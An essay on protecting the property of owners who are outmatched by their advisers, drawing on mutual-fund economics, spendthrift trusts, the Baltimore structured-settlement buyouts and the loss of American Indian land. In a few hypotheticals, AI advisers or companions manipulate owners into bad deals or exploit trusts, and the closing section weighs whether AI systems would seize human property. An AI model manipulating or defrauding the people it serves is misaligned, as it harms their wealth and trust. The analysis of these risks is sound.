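A skilled and loyal adviser may still leave a client no richer. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green 2004) explains how this can happen when good managers are scarce. Suppose a manager can find investments that return 10 percentage points more than an index fund with the same risk. The more she invests, the more her trades move prices against her. With $100 million, she earns an extra $10 million but loses $5 million to trading costs. Assume that $100 million is the most profitable size, so each dollar invested beyond it adds more to trading costs than to earnings.

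Investors see her record and send her money until they can no longer expect to beat the index fund. If she charges 1 percent, her fund grows to $500 million. She actively manages $100 million, puts the other $400 million in the index, and collects $5 million in fees, which is the whole surplus. Her clients earn what an index fund would have paid. She keeps the profit from her skill because it is rare and investors' money is plentiful.

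The client neither gains nor loses from this skill, because she could have expected the same return without the manager. In a 2002 version of their paper, Berk and Green found the data consistent with about 80 percent of active managers having enough skill to earn back their fees. Farnsworth (2025) argues in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* that the model is wrong about what happens when investment returns push a fund away from its best size, and offers an alternative. That criticism doesn't undermine the point that people with a scarce skill can charge for it.

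The model leaves out disloyal managers and assumes that investors know as much about a manager's ability as she does. If a manager secretly took another 1 percent a year, her clients would fall behind the index.

It also matters that the client can buy an index fund herself. She may have no such alternative when she needs help with contracts. Suppose she would lose 3 percent of her wealth a year to bad deals without an adviser, and only one company offers an adviser she can trust. That company could charge her 2.9 percent a year. She would be right to pay, but her wealth would shrink almost as fast as before.

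Competition among AI managers could change this, because a company can copy a skilled program far more easily than it can train another skilled person. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a single expert keeps the whole gain from honest service, while two or more competing experts pass it all on to their customers. Under such competition, an AI adviser that saved an owner $10,000 a year on contracts and cost $50 to run would charge little more than $50. Investors would benefit mainly from lower fees, because thousands of equally good systems would buy the same underpriced shares until the bargains disappeared, and their clients would still earn roughly the market return.

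Fees would fall this far only if owners could recognize several advisers as trustworthy. If many advisers were skilled but few could prove their loyalty, those few would charge for that proof instead. A public test of loyalty, such as rerunning an AI manager's decisions with the company names changed, might lower fees as well as expose cheats, because more advisers could prove their loyalty.

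## Inalienable property and spendthrift trusts

An owner who can't tell which advisers to trust could hold some of her property in a form that she can't sell or give away, even if an adviser persuades her to try. If the law won't recognize a sale of her house, a buyer who persuades her to sign the deed doesn't get the house. Lawyers have used restrictions like this for centuries to protect heirs, wives and people who were bad with money, though other lawyers have found ways around them.

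### Rules that forbid a sale

Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) distinguishes three ways the law can protect what someone owns. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants an owner's house must buy it at a price she accepts. Under a *liability rule*, someone can take the house without her consent by paying a price set by a court or other public body. An *inalienability rule* forbids her to transfer it. All three can apply to the same house. The owner may refuse any private offer, but the government can take the house for a road if it pays compensation, and a sale she makes while drunk may be invalid. A property rule relies on the owner to judge the price, which an outmatched owner does badly.

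Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons for forbidding sales. A landowner who sells to a polluter harms his neighbors, and if there are too many of them to bargain with him, a ban may be the most efficient solution. Other harms are hard to value in money, such as the distress people feel when someone sells himself into slavery or risks everything and ends up penniless. A person may also want to restrict herself, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Calabresi and Melamed call this *self-paternalism*. They distinguish it from *true paternalism*, in which other people decide that they know better than she does, as when the law restricts children.

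Bans can also have hidden motives. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a zoning rule that preserves open space, supposedly to help the poor, when it actually benefits suburban residents. A law requiring humans to keep their wealth in trusts would likewise greatly benefit the companies that collected the trustees' fees.

In 1985, the law professor Susan Rose-Ackerman treated bans on sale partly as a remedy for markets that work badly, including those where buyers lack information or people can't coordinate. Suppose a company offers each of another firm's million shareholders $1,000 for her vote, and would use the votes to run the firm in a way that costs each of them $5,000. One vote makes no difference, so every shareholder gains by selling, whatever the others do. But if they all sell, each ends up $4,000 poorer, so a ban on selling votes would make them all better off.

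Radin (1987), in *Market-Inalienability*, argued on moral grounds that some things are so bound up with a person's identity that treating them as replaceable by money harms her. A home can be one of them, because it gives someone a stable place to build a life. Radin did not extend this to a robber baron's attachment to his business empire. Her argument would protect a widow's house more than an index fund, since one share in a fund is as good as another. Even for the house, it doesn't require a complete ban on sales, because people can love a home that has a market price.

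### Insult and poverty

Someone barred from selling her own property could reasonably feel insulted, because the ban treats her as unfit to decide. Many disability advocates dislike the same thing about guardianship. Radin replies that freedom includes the ability to develop as a person, and that some bans on sale protect this. That would hardly satisfy a healthy woman who wants to sell her house and move closer to her daughter. The insult is much smaller if she chose the restriction herself.

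A ban on selling property can also make its owner poorer. Suppose a woman owns $500,000 of shares that she can't sell or borrow against, and they pay her $20,000 a year. If she needs a $60,000 operation, she would have to save her entire income for three years.

Radin calls this kind of dilemma a *double bind*. Poor people sometimes sell things that nobody should have to sell, but stopping them takes away the money without removing the need for it. She thinks justice then requires looking at how wealth is distributed. In the meantime, she would decide case by case, sometimes using partial restrictions. For example, she would legalize prostitution but forbid pimping and probably advertising. A similar rule for houses might let a widow sell hers but forbid anyone to pay her AI assistant a commission for suggesting the sale.

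### How a spendthrift trust works

A trust can restrict what an owner does with her wealth without freezing the investments. Suppose a father gives $1 million to a bank and tells it to invest the money and pay his daughter the income. He is the *settlor*, the bank is the *trustee*, and she is the *beneficiary*. The bank legally owns the investments and can buy and sell them, but must do so for her benefit. If the father adds a *spendthrift clause*, she can't sell or give away her future payments, and her creditors generally can't seize them before she receives them.

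Most American states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law whose text and official comments appear in the Colorado Bar Association's *Creditor's Claims; Spendthrift and Discretionary Trusts* (2019). Under the code, a spendthrift clause must stop both the daughter's sales and her creditors' claims, so her father can't shut out her creditors while leaving her free to sell. If she signs away next year's income anyway, the bank may choose to honor her instruction, but she can withdraw it for any payment the bank hasn't yet made.

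The protection ends when the money reaches her, and a creditor can then take it from her bank account. Her child, spouse or former spouse can reach the payments sooner with a court order for support. So can someone with a judgment for services that protected her interest in the trust, such as a lawyer who sued a dishonest trustee, and the government where a statute allows it, for example to collect taxes. The father can strengthen the trust by letting the bank decide whether to pay his daughter at all. Ordinary creditors then can't force the bank to pay, even if it is abusing its discretion.

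The daughter usually couldn't set up such a trust for herself. Under the code, her creditors could reach as much of the trust as the trustee could pay her. Otherwise people could borrow money, put it in trust and refuse to repay it. Getzler (2009) notes in *Transplantation and Mutation in Anglo-American Trust Law* that some American states now let people protect their own money this way.

### The American and English rules

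In the leading American case, *Broadway National Bank v. Adams* (1882), Charles Adams's brother had left $75,000 in trust for him. The trustee was to pay Charles the income twice a year, free from the control of his creditors. A bank he owed money sued for the income, and Chief Justice Morton ruled against it. Morton reasoned that the brother could have given Charles nothing, so he could also give him income that became his only when the trustee paid it. The bank had no right to rely on money it couldn't reach, and it could have read the will in the public records before lending.

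Nobody had to show that Charles lacked mental capacity. An owner whom AI systems outmatch could therefore have the same protection, even if she would pass any test of competence. Morton also pointed out that the trust did not make the money inalienable, since the trustee could sell the investments and Charles could spend the income once he received it.

English judges thought that a right to income for life had to include the right to sell it, but they let a settlor grant income that would end if the recipient went bankrupt. English lawyers used this exception to create the *protective trust*, for which the Trustee Act 1925 supplies standard terms. If the beneficiary tries to sell his income, his right to it ends, and the trustees then decide how much to pay him, his spouse and his children. A swindler who persuades him to sign over the income therefore gets nothing. But the victim must depend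 on the trustees' judgment for as long as the trust lasts, whereas under an American spendthrift trust his payments would continue.

Getzler calls it a paradox that republican America let the dead control property more tightly than aristocratic England did. He suggests that wealthy Americans may have wanted to escape market pressures in a country where credit was volatile and many men went bankrupt at least once. In 1875, Justice Miller of the US Supreme Court defended a parent's right to protect children from their own "improvidence, or incapacity for self-protection".

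The two countries also differ on whether a beneficiary can end a trust early. In *Saunders v. Vautier* (1841), a will left East India stock in trust for a man until he turned 25. At 21 he wanted to marry and asked for the stock. The court gave it to him because nobody else had an interest in it. In England, competent adult beneficiaries who together own everything in a trust can usually end it, whatever the settlor wanted.

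Adelbert Claflin tried the same thing in Massachusetts. His father's will gave him $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the rest of his share at 30. After collecting the first payment, he sued for the remainder. In *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), Justice Field ruled against him because the father was entitled to stage the payments and the son was less likely to waste money that the trustees still held.

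But the will had no spendthrift clause, so Adelbert could still sell his right to the later payments. A buyer would have wanted a discount for the wait. If Adelbert had sold, his father's precaution would have cost him money without stopping him from spending his inheritance early. A delay therefore protects an heir much better if he also can't sell the payments in advance.

### The common recovery

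An *entail* was an English restriction that kept land in a family. The current holder could use the land during his life but couldn't sell it in a way that ended his descendants' right to inherit it. By the late fifteenth century, lawyers were getting around this with the *common recovery*, a lawsuit in which the parties cooperated.

Suppose Thomas held an entailed estate and wanted to sell it to William. William sued him, falsely claiming to be the true owner. Thomas answered that a third man had guaranteed his title, and called on that man to defend it. The third man, often a minor court official who did this for a fee, admitted the guarantee and then disappeared from the case. The judge awarded the estate to William and ordered the third man to compensate Thomas with land of equal value, which would go to Thomas's heirs in place of the old estate. But the third man had no land, so the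 heirs' claim was worthless, and William held the estate free of the entail.

The judges knew these lawsuits were shams but tolerated them for more than three centuries. In 1833 Parliament abolished the procedure and let landowners break an entail with a deed.

Families responded to the common recovery with the *strict settlement*, which gave the father only a life interest and entailed the land on his son. The father couldn't break the entail alone. When the son came of age, his father pressed him, often with the offer of an allowance, to join in a new settlement that would tie up the estate for another generation. Many estates stayed together only because sons kept agreeing to this.

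### Buying payments from lead-poisoning victims

A *structured settlement* pays an injured person compensation in installments, often over decades, so that he can't spend it all at once. In Baltimore, many people poisoned by lead paint as children won such settlements from landlords. WCLK's *Baltimore Lead-Poison Victims Lose Money In Settlements* (2016) is an interview with the Washington Post reporter Terrence McCoy, who found that companies had bought poor victims' future payments for a fraction of their value.

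From 2013 to 2015, one of these companies, Access Funding, made such deals with 100 people in Maryland, who gave up payments worth almost $18 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Maryland is suing this company that made millions off lead-poisoning victims* (2019). More than 70 of them had been poisoned by lead as children. One was Freddie Gray, whose death in police custody led to riots in 2015.

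Public Citizen's *Taking advantage of lead-poisoning victims* quotes the Post's account of a woman it calls Rose, who sold 420 monthly payments that would have run from 2017 to 2052. The payments totaled nearly $574,000 and had a *present value*, their worth as a single sum today, of about $338,000. She got less than $63,000, under 19 percent of the present value. At present value, she could have raised the same amount by selling less than a fifth of her payments. The Associated Press (2016) reported a federal complaint alleging that sellers in 158 Maryland cases typically got more than she did, about 30 percent of the present value.

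These sales were supposed to have safeguards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which brought the complaint, notes that 49 states require a court to approve them. Maryland also required sellers to consult an independent adviser. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB enters into settlement with purchaser of structured settlements* (2021) reports the agency's allegation that Access Funding steered sellers to a lawyer to meet this requirement. The CFPB says the company paid him directly. Access Funding also allegedly knew that many sellers had serious cognitive impairments. Orrick InfoBytes' *District Court enters consent order in 2016 CFPB structured settlement action* (2022) adds that sellers who had taken a cash advance were allegedly told they had to complete the sale.

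In 2021, Access Funding and two of its executives agreed to a proposed order requiring them to give up $40,000 and pay a $10,000 penalty. Maryland had filed its own lawsuit, but the Washington Post predicted in a headline, quoted in KFF Health News' *Maryland Attorney General's Lead Poisoning Lawsuit Cites Company's 'Outrageous Abuse'* (2019), that the state would struggle to get money for the victims. The CFPB has since begun paying compensation.

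The judges needed only a list of payments and an interest rate to calculate the present value and see how little the sellers were getting. A firm rule against sales below, say, 90 percent of present value would have blocked the typical deal without anyone having to assess what the seller understood. But some sellers were desperate for cash, and blocking bad offers would not have produced better ones.

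### Protecting capital without trapping the owner

If a trust protects an owner's capital, anyone who wants her money will go after the income once she receives it. He may also try to corrupt the trustee, who controls far more than any one payment. And the stricter the trust's rules are, the harder it is for her to adapt when the economy changes. Suppose her mother set up a trust with these terms:

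- Neither the owner nor the trustee can sell, give away or borrow against the right to the capital.
- The trustee pays her 4 percent of the capital's value each year, in monthly installments.
- The trustee may hold only broad index funds, in proportions set by a published formula.
- Any change to the terms takes three years, and she can cancel it at any time before then.

If the trust starts with $1 million and earns 10 percent a year, it grows by about 6 percent a year after paying her, even if she overpays for everything she buys. If swindlers took every payment for five years, she would lose about $225,000, but the trust would still grow to $1.34 million. She would have no money from the trust to live on during that time, so her trustee might do better to pay her rent and grocery bills directly.

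A lender could try to take her income without formally buying it. He gives her $100,000 in return for a promise to pay him $2,500 a month for twenty years. He can't claim the money from the trustee, but if she stops paying, he can sue and have her bank account emptied after each trust payment arrives. In practice, she has sold three quarters of her first year's income and much of her later income. In the United States, she might escape through bankruptcy, which can cancel many debts, because bankruptcy courts respect valid spendthrift clauses. Careful lenders would foresee this and lend her less, which would protect her but also make it harder for her to pay for an operation.

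The trust could reduce her need for lenders by advancing up to two years' payments in an emergency. If she took $80,000 and repaid it over ten years without interest, she would receive $8,000 less each year. Swindlers would try to invent emergencies, but the cap on the advance would limit what they could get.

They could also exploit the exceptions for support and legal services. Someone who can't buy her income might marry her, divorce her and ask a court for support. An AI law firm might persuade her to sue an honest trustee, then try to collect a huge bill from her trust payments. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a court can limit how much these creditors take, so she would depend on the judge to notice the exploitation.

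The three-year delay might not stop an AI companion that speaks to her every evening. Suppose she had to confirm a change every three months, twelve times in all, and the companion had an even chance of getting her to agree each time. If each decision were independent of the others, the change would go through about once in 4,000 attempts. If the first conversation settled her view for good, it would go through about half the time. She would be safer if the change also needed the consent of someone who gained nothing from it and took advice from a different AI system.

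English law would undermine the delay if the owner were the only beneficiary, because she could demand the whole fund at once and hand it over. Her mother could prevent this by leaving the capital to the owner's children after the owner's death. But once the children were adults, they and the owner could agree to end the trust, so a swindler would try to persuade the whole family. In the United States, the *Claflin* rule would normally require the trustee to refuse while the mother's purpose in creating the trust still mattered.

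Corrupting the trustee would do the most damage. Limiting the trustee to index funds helps because anyone can check its holdings against the formula. A separate company could also hold the shares so that the trustee couldn't simply take them. But whoever sets the index could add overpriced companies in which it had a stake. The trustee could also stage a modern common recovery by letting a friendly company sue for the trust's property and not defending the case. To prevent that, the law could give the children or a public official the right to defend it.

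The restrictions on holdings could also become expensive. Suppose listed companies return 5 percent a year while new AI companies outside the index return 30 percent. If the trust takes three years to change its formula, she will have about 53 percent of what she would have had by switching immediately. A sensible trust would let the trustee add new kinds of investment faster than it could release capital, provided the trustee bought them at public market prices and in the same proportions as other investors. But if the best companies sold no shares to the public, even a flexible trust could not buy them.

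A fixed percentage also doesn't guarantee a livable income. If the market fell by half, her payments would drop from $40,000 to $20,000. If the trust kept paying $40,000, it would be spending 8 percent of what remained each year and might run out. Someone with only $100,000 in such a trust would get $4,000 a year and would still need public support.

The trust would protect best against the sudden loss of a fortune. It would protect less against high prices, and not at all against a legislature that let everyone sell, as Congress did for the owners of much restricted American Indian land in the early twentieth century.

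## American Indian land before and after sale restrictions were lifted

Early in the twentieth century, the United States let many American Indians sell land it had previously barred them from selling, and they lost most of it. This is the closest large historical test of whether formal title protects people who must do business under another society's law and in its language. The owners were at a disadvantage because the other side had the army, wrote the statutes and knew what a mortgage could do, not because it was more intelligent. Indian owners could learn about mortgages too, so their disadvantage could shrink over time, whereas humans might never catch up with far more capable AI systems.

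### Treaties and a single buyer

English settlers at first bought land from Indians by private contract. The law professor Stuart Banner argues that many of these purchases were genuine trades. *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (Foner, 2006), a review of Banner's book of the same name, explains that the sellers wanted manufactured goods and European allies, and that epidemics had left them with more land than they could use. By the 1760s, one land dealer was complaining that it was hard to buy land from Indians without overpaying.

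In 1763 the king ended private purchases of Indian land and reserved the right to buy it for the Crown. Congress took similar control in 1790 by making Indian land sales invalid without a federal treaty. These rules protected tribes from private swindlers but also removed rival bidders. Suppose a tribe values some land at $10,000 and settlers would pay $100,000 for it. Competing settlers would push the price toward $100,000, but a government that is the only lawful buyer can offer $15,000 and resell the land to the settlers. Banner thinks the change weakened Indians' bargaining position, according to another review of *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (Oberly 2006). The new federal government also expected to get much of its income from reselling Indian land, so it profited from low purchase prices.

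The change also gave settlers less reason to care whether Indians' ownership was valid. Settlers who had bought their farms from Indians needed it to be valid because their own titles were otherwise worthless, but those who got their titles from the government did not. In 1823 the Supreme Court decided in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* that Indians had only a right to occupy their land.

After independence, the United States briefly claimed that Indians had forfeited their land by siding with Britain. By the 1790s it had gone back to buying land, because constant war was more expensive. But many of the purchases followed a military defeat. In 1814, Andrew Jackson imposed a treaty on the defeated Creeks in which they gave up much of Georgia and Alabama. Banner writes that Indians lost much more land by purchase than by conquest. Foner objects that Banner gives no figures and that treaties like this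 one were still conquest.

Some tribes restricted sales themselves. The Creek and Cherokee forbade village leaders to sell land without the national council's permission, and executed some prominent men who did, according to ICT's *How US Allotment Policy Devastated Native Lands*. The ban did not save the Cherokee homeland, because the buyer's own government decided whether the seller had complied with it. In 1835 federal officials signed a removal treaty with a small faction that had no authority from the council, and the Senate ratified it.

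Federal restrictions could fail too. New York State bought land from the Cayuga in 1795 and 1807 without the federal approval that the law required. A court awarded the tribe $248 million in 2001, but an appeals court overturned the award in 2005 because the Cayuga had waited too long to sue.

### Who was competent to sell

The Dawes Act of 1887 let the president divide reservations into individual farms, called *allotments*. Heads of households received 160 acres, and single adults and orphans received 80. The government held each allotment in trust for 25 years, when the owner could use the land but not sell it. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) describes an alliance between reformers, who thought private property would help Indians assimilate, and politicians and speculators, who wanted the land for white settlers. The reformers insisted on the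 trust period to give new owners time to gain experience.

The Burke Act of 1906 allowed the Secretary of the Interior to end the trust period early whenever he was satisfied that an owner was, in the wording of Justia's *2023 U.S. Code* (2023), "competent and capable of managing his or her affairs". The owner then received the land in *fee simple*, which is full ownership, including the right to sell or mortgage. Creditors could not take the land for debts older than the new title, but they could take it for later ones. Local governments could also tax the land, so a family that had never paid land tax could lose its farm by not paying. According to *Burke Act*, an encyclopedia article, officials did not notify some owners that they had been declared competent.

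Officials often based these rulings on poor evidence of whether someone could manage a farm or understand a deed. Dippel and Frye (2019), in *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households*, describe the promise of full title as an incentive to assimilate. Owners tried to impress the local agent by going to church and wearing what officials called civilized dress. In 1917 the Commissioner of Indian Affairs largely replaced individual assessments of ability with a policy of releasing most adults with less than half Indian ancestry from federal control.

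Congress had already done this openly for the Chippewa of the White Earth reservation in Minnesota, where it removed all restrictions from adults of mixed ancestry. The federal government sued on behalf of such owners, alleging that buyers had cheated them, and argued that Congress had not found everyone of mixed ancestry to be competent. In *United States v. Waller* (1917), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government could no longer bring such suits because these owners were now free to manage their own affairs. The owners could still sue on their own if they discovered the fraud and could pay a lawyer.

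A competence ruling under the Burke Act also covered every decision about the land at once, so an owner who could sensibly lease out a pasture became free to mortgage the whole farm. Officials lost nothing if they judged badly, and they could have motives unrelated to the owner's ability. Some faced pressure to free land for white buyers. The economist Fred McChesney has argued that the Bureau of Indian Affairs had the opposite incentive, to keep land in trust so that it would have something to administer.

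### Acres taken and acres sold

Indians held about 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, according to FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)*. Other counts put the 1934 figure at about 52 million. Bad bargains by individual owners can explain only part of the loss. By the usual estimate, tribes gave up about 60 million acres that the government acquired from them or declared "surplus" after allotment and opened to settlers, and individual owners lost about 27 million more.

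The timing supports this breakdown. In Butler and Gutmann's *Land under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Indian Affairs*, the total falls from 136.4 million acres in 1887 to 104.3 million in 1890. Individual sales can hardly explain this loss of 32 million acres, because the 25-year trust periods had barely begun.

Most of the surplus land is better described as expropriated than as lost through trade. The government generally paid something for it, but Congress controlled how the tribes' money was spent, and tribes often could not refuse to sell. In 1903 the Supreme Court let Congress dispose of Kiowa, Comanche and Apache land even though a treaty required the consent of three quarters of the adult men.

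The 27 million acres are less than a third of the total loss, but their loss comes closer to a wealth drain. UCLA Anderson Review's *Ownership Structure of Tribal Land Exacts a Multibillion-Dollar Penalty* puts the land allotted to individuals at nearly 41 million acres, so about two thirds of it left Indian ownership. Much of the remaining third was still in trust in 1934, when the Indian Reorganization Act ended allotment and extended the trusts indefinitely. Owners must therefore have lost the great majority of the land they became able to sell.

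Acreage does not show what the sellers received. Someone who sold a dry, remote farm at a fair price and bought a house in town gave up land without losing wealth. But many sellers had debts or taxes to pay, and others lost their land to foreclosure, so it is unlikely that most of them did well.

### Guardians of the Osage

The Osage of Oklahoma had more protection than most tribes and far more money. When they divided their reservation in 1906, they kept the oil and gas rights in common. Each of the 2,229 enrolled members got an equal share of the income, called a *headright*. In 1923 the tribe received more than $30 million, or over $13,000 per headright, and some people had inherited several headrights.

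Local courts appointed guardians for many Osage adults, usually white lawyers and businessmen. The courts again decided mainly by ancestry, and people with no white ancestors nearly always got a guardian. From 1921 Congress also limited most adults without a certificate of competency to $1,000 every three months, even if their headrights had earned much more.

A guardian who owned a shop could send his ward there and charge whatever he liked. One guardian bought a car for $250 and resold it to his ward for $1,250. A government study estimated that guardians had stolen at least $8 million directly from their wards' accounts by 1925. That is about a quarter of what the tribe received in 1923 alone, and it excludes inflated prices and fees.

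Other people killed for headrights, which an Osage under restrictions could not sell but an outsider could inherit. In the early 1920s, Mollie Burkhart's relatives died one after another. Someone shot her sister Anna, and a bomb killed another sister, Rita, and Rita's husband. Much of the family's oil income was passing to Mollie, and her white husband, Ernest, stood to inherit from her. His uncle, a rich cattleman named William Hale, had organized the killings. Both men received life sentences but were later paroled. At least two dozen Osage were murdered or died suspiciously in these years, and many of the cases were never solved.

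In 1925 Congress barred people who were not Osage from inheriting headrights from anyone of half or more Osage ancestry. The ban on sales had largely worked, and Osage people still own most of the headrights. But the ban did not protect the income once a guardian controlled it, and people could get around it through inheritance. The case is good evidence that a court appointment does not make a manager loyal. We can infer little from it about how guardians would behave under independent supervision, because the judges who were supposed to supervise these guardians belonged to the same small business community.

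### The cost of land that nobody can sell

Land that stayed in trust was safe from sale but became less useful. Because the 1934 law stopped the process midway, many reservations are still a checkerboard of trust plots and fee-simple plots. Dippel and colleagues used satellite images to compare 160-acre plots within squares two miles on a side, where the two kinds of plot had similar soil, elevation and slope. The newest version of the study finds that fee-simple plots are 13 percent more likely to be developed than trust plots and have 35 percent more land in cultivation.

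Officials might have released the land of better farmers first, and their descendants might still farm more. To account for this, Dippel and colleagues used the year each plot was allotted. Children born later got their land later, so the 1934 law was more likely to stop them from getting full title, however well they farmed. This method gave a larger effect than the simple comparison between neighbors.

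Restricted owners have trouble borrowing because a bank can't seize trust land if they fail to repay. American Indians have by far the highest rate of mobile-home ownership in the country, partly because a lender can repossess a mobile home but not a house fixed to trust land.

The other problem is that ownership becomes more divided with each generation. If an owner dies without a will, all the heirs share the plot, and none of them can sell or mortgage it to buy out the others. Turtle Talk's *New Scholarship on Property Institutions and Income Dissipation in Indian Country* (2014) includes a summary of research by Jacob Russ and Thomas Stratmann, who blame the restrictions for splitting the land into millions of shared claims. The average plot now has 13 claimants. By 1987, one 40-acre tract on the Lake Traverse reservation had 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents a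 year in rent.

An early version of the study by Dippel and colleagues estimated that full title would raise the value of an acre by $973 to $4,765. UCLA Anderson Review reports a range of $4,000 to $15,000 from another version, so these figures are very rough. They are based on land prices outside the reservations, and some of the added value would come from what owners would have to spend on buildings and crops.

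But more productive land doesn't necessarily mean richer Indian families. Satellite images show whether someone is growing wheat, but not whether the original owner's grandchildren or a stranger gets the money. *Who Gains from Individual Property Rights* (Jordan and Heilmayr, 2024) studied the division of communal land among the Mapuche, Chile's largest indigenous group. It found that individual ownership improved land use and living conditions within the former reservations, but the descendants of the original community did not share in the benefits because many owners had lost their plots through sales.

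By a rough calculation, a restriction might still leave some families better off. If full title raises a plot's output by 35 percent, a restricted plot produces about 74 percent as much as one with full title (1/1.35 ≈ 0.74). A family that keeps the restricted plot therefore does better than one that gets full title and sells for less than 74 percent of the land's value. This leaves out two drawbacks of the restriction, the lost chance to borrow and the continual splitting of shares. It also assumes an honest trustee. The federal government managed the income from trust land so badly that it agreed to pay $3.4 billion to settle a lawsuit brought by the Blackfeet banker Elouise Cobell and other account holders.

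Some of these costs come from how the restriction works rather than from the ban on outside sales. Since 1974, land owned by tribes as a whole has developed about as fast as land in fee simple, even though individuals can't sell tribal land either. A tribe can decide what to build without asking 439 owners. Between 1993 and 2006, Mexico gave indigenous farmers full title to land they had long used and let each community decide whether its members could sell to outsiders. Heirs could then buy one another out without opening the community's land to everyone. But with few permitted buyers, an owner who needs to leave may have to accept a low price.

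### Were the takings irrational?

Assadi argues that when taking a weaker group's property benefited the takers, the groups usually had no common legal system. He says seizing Indian land did not benefit the takers because they had a cheaper alternative. Thomas Jefferson's policy was to persuade tribes to adopt modern farming, which Assadi says would have let them live on perhaps a tenth of their land and give up the rest without harm. Jackson instead broke treaties and drove out the Cherokee, which gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises and fight. The return to buying land in the 1790s supports Assadi's view that open seizure is expensive. His account of Jefferson's policy is less convincing because, as Foner notes, Indians had already been farming for centuries.

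The allotment period fits his argument much less well. Owners with fee-simple titles lost their land even though they were inside the American legal system. They held the same kind of deed as their white neighbors and could use the same courts, and by 1924 all American Indians were citizens. Foreclosing on an owner for unpaid taxes did not start a war or give other farmers a reason to stop investing, so acquiring land this way could be very profitable.

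Assadi could fairly reply that these owners were never full members of the political system. Congress could override their treaties, officials decided who was competent, and some states still kept Indians from voting. Equal political rights might well have prevented much of the loss of surplus land. They would have done less for an owner who lost his farm through a mortgage he did not understand, because the same rules applied to everyone else.

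The surplus land poses a different problem for Assadi. The government took tens of millions of acres over several decades, and white landowners did not panic. A white farmer in Iowa knew he would never become an Indian, so he had no reason to think the government would take his land next. Assadi's weaker AI systems might feel less safe, because they expect to become obsolete like the humans. But if humans lost their property for being human rather than for being obsolete, these systems could be as confident as the farmer.

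On AXRP, Filan worried that once one group's property rights had been violated, others would have less reason to respect them. Assadi suggested that AI systems might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Filan pointed out that the country would have had a hard time policing Andrew Jackson.
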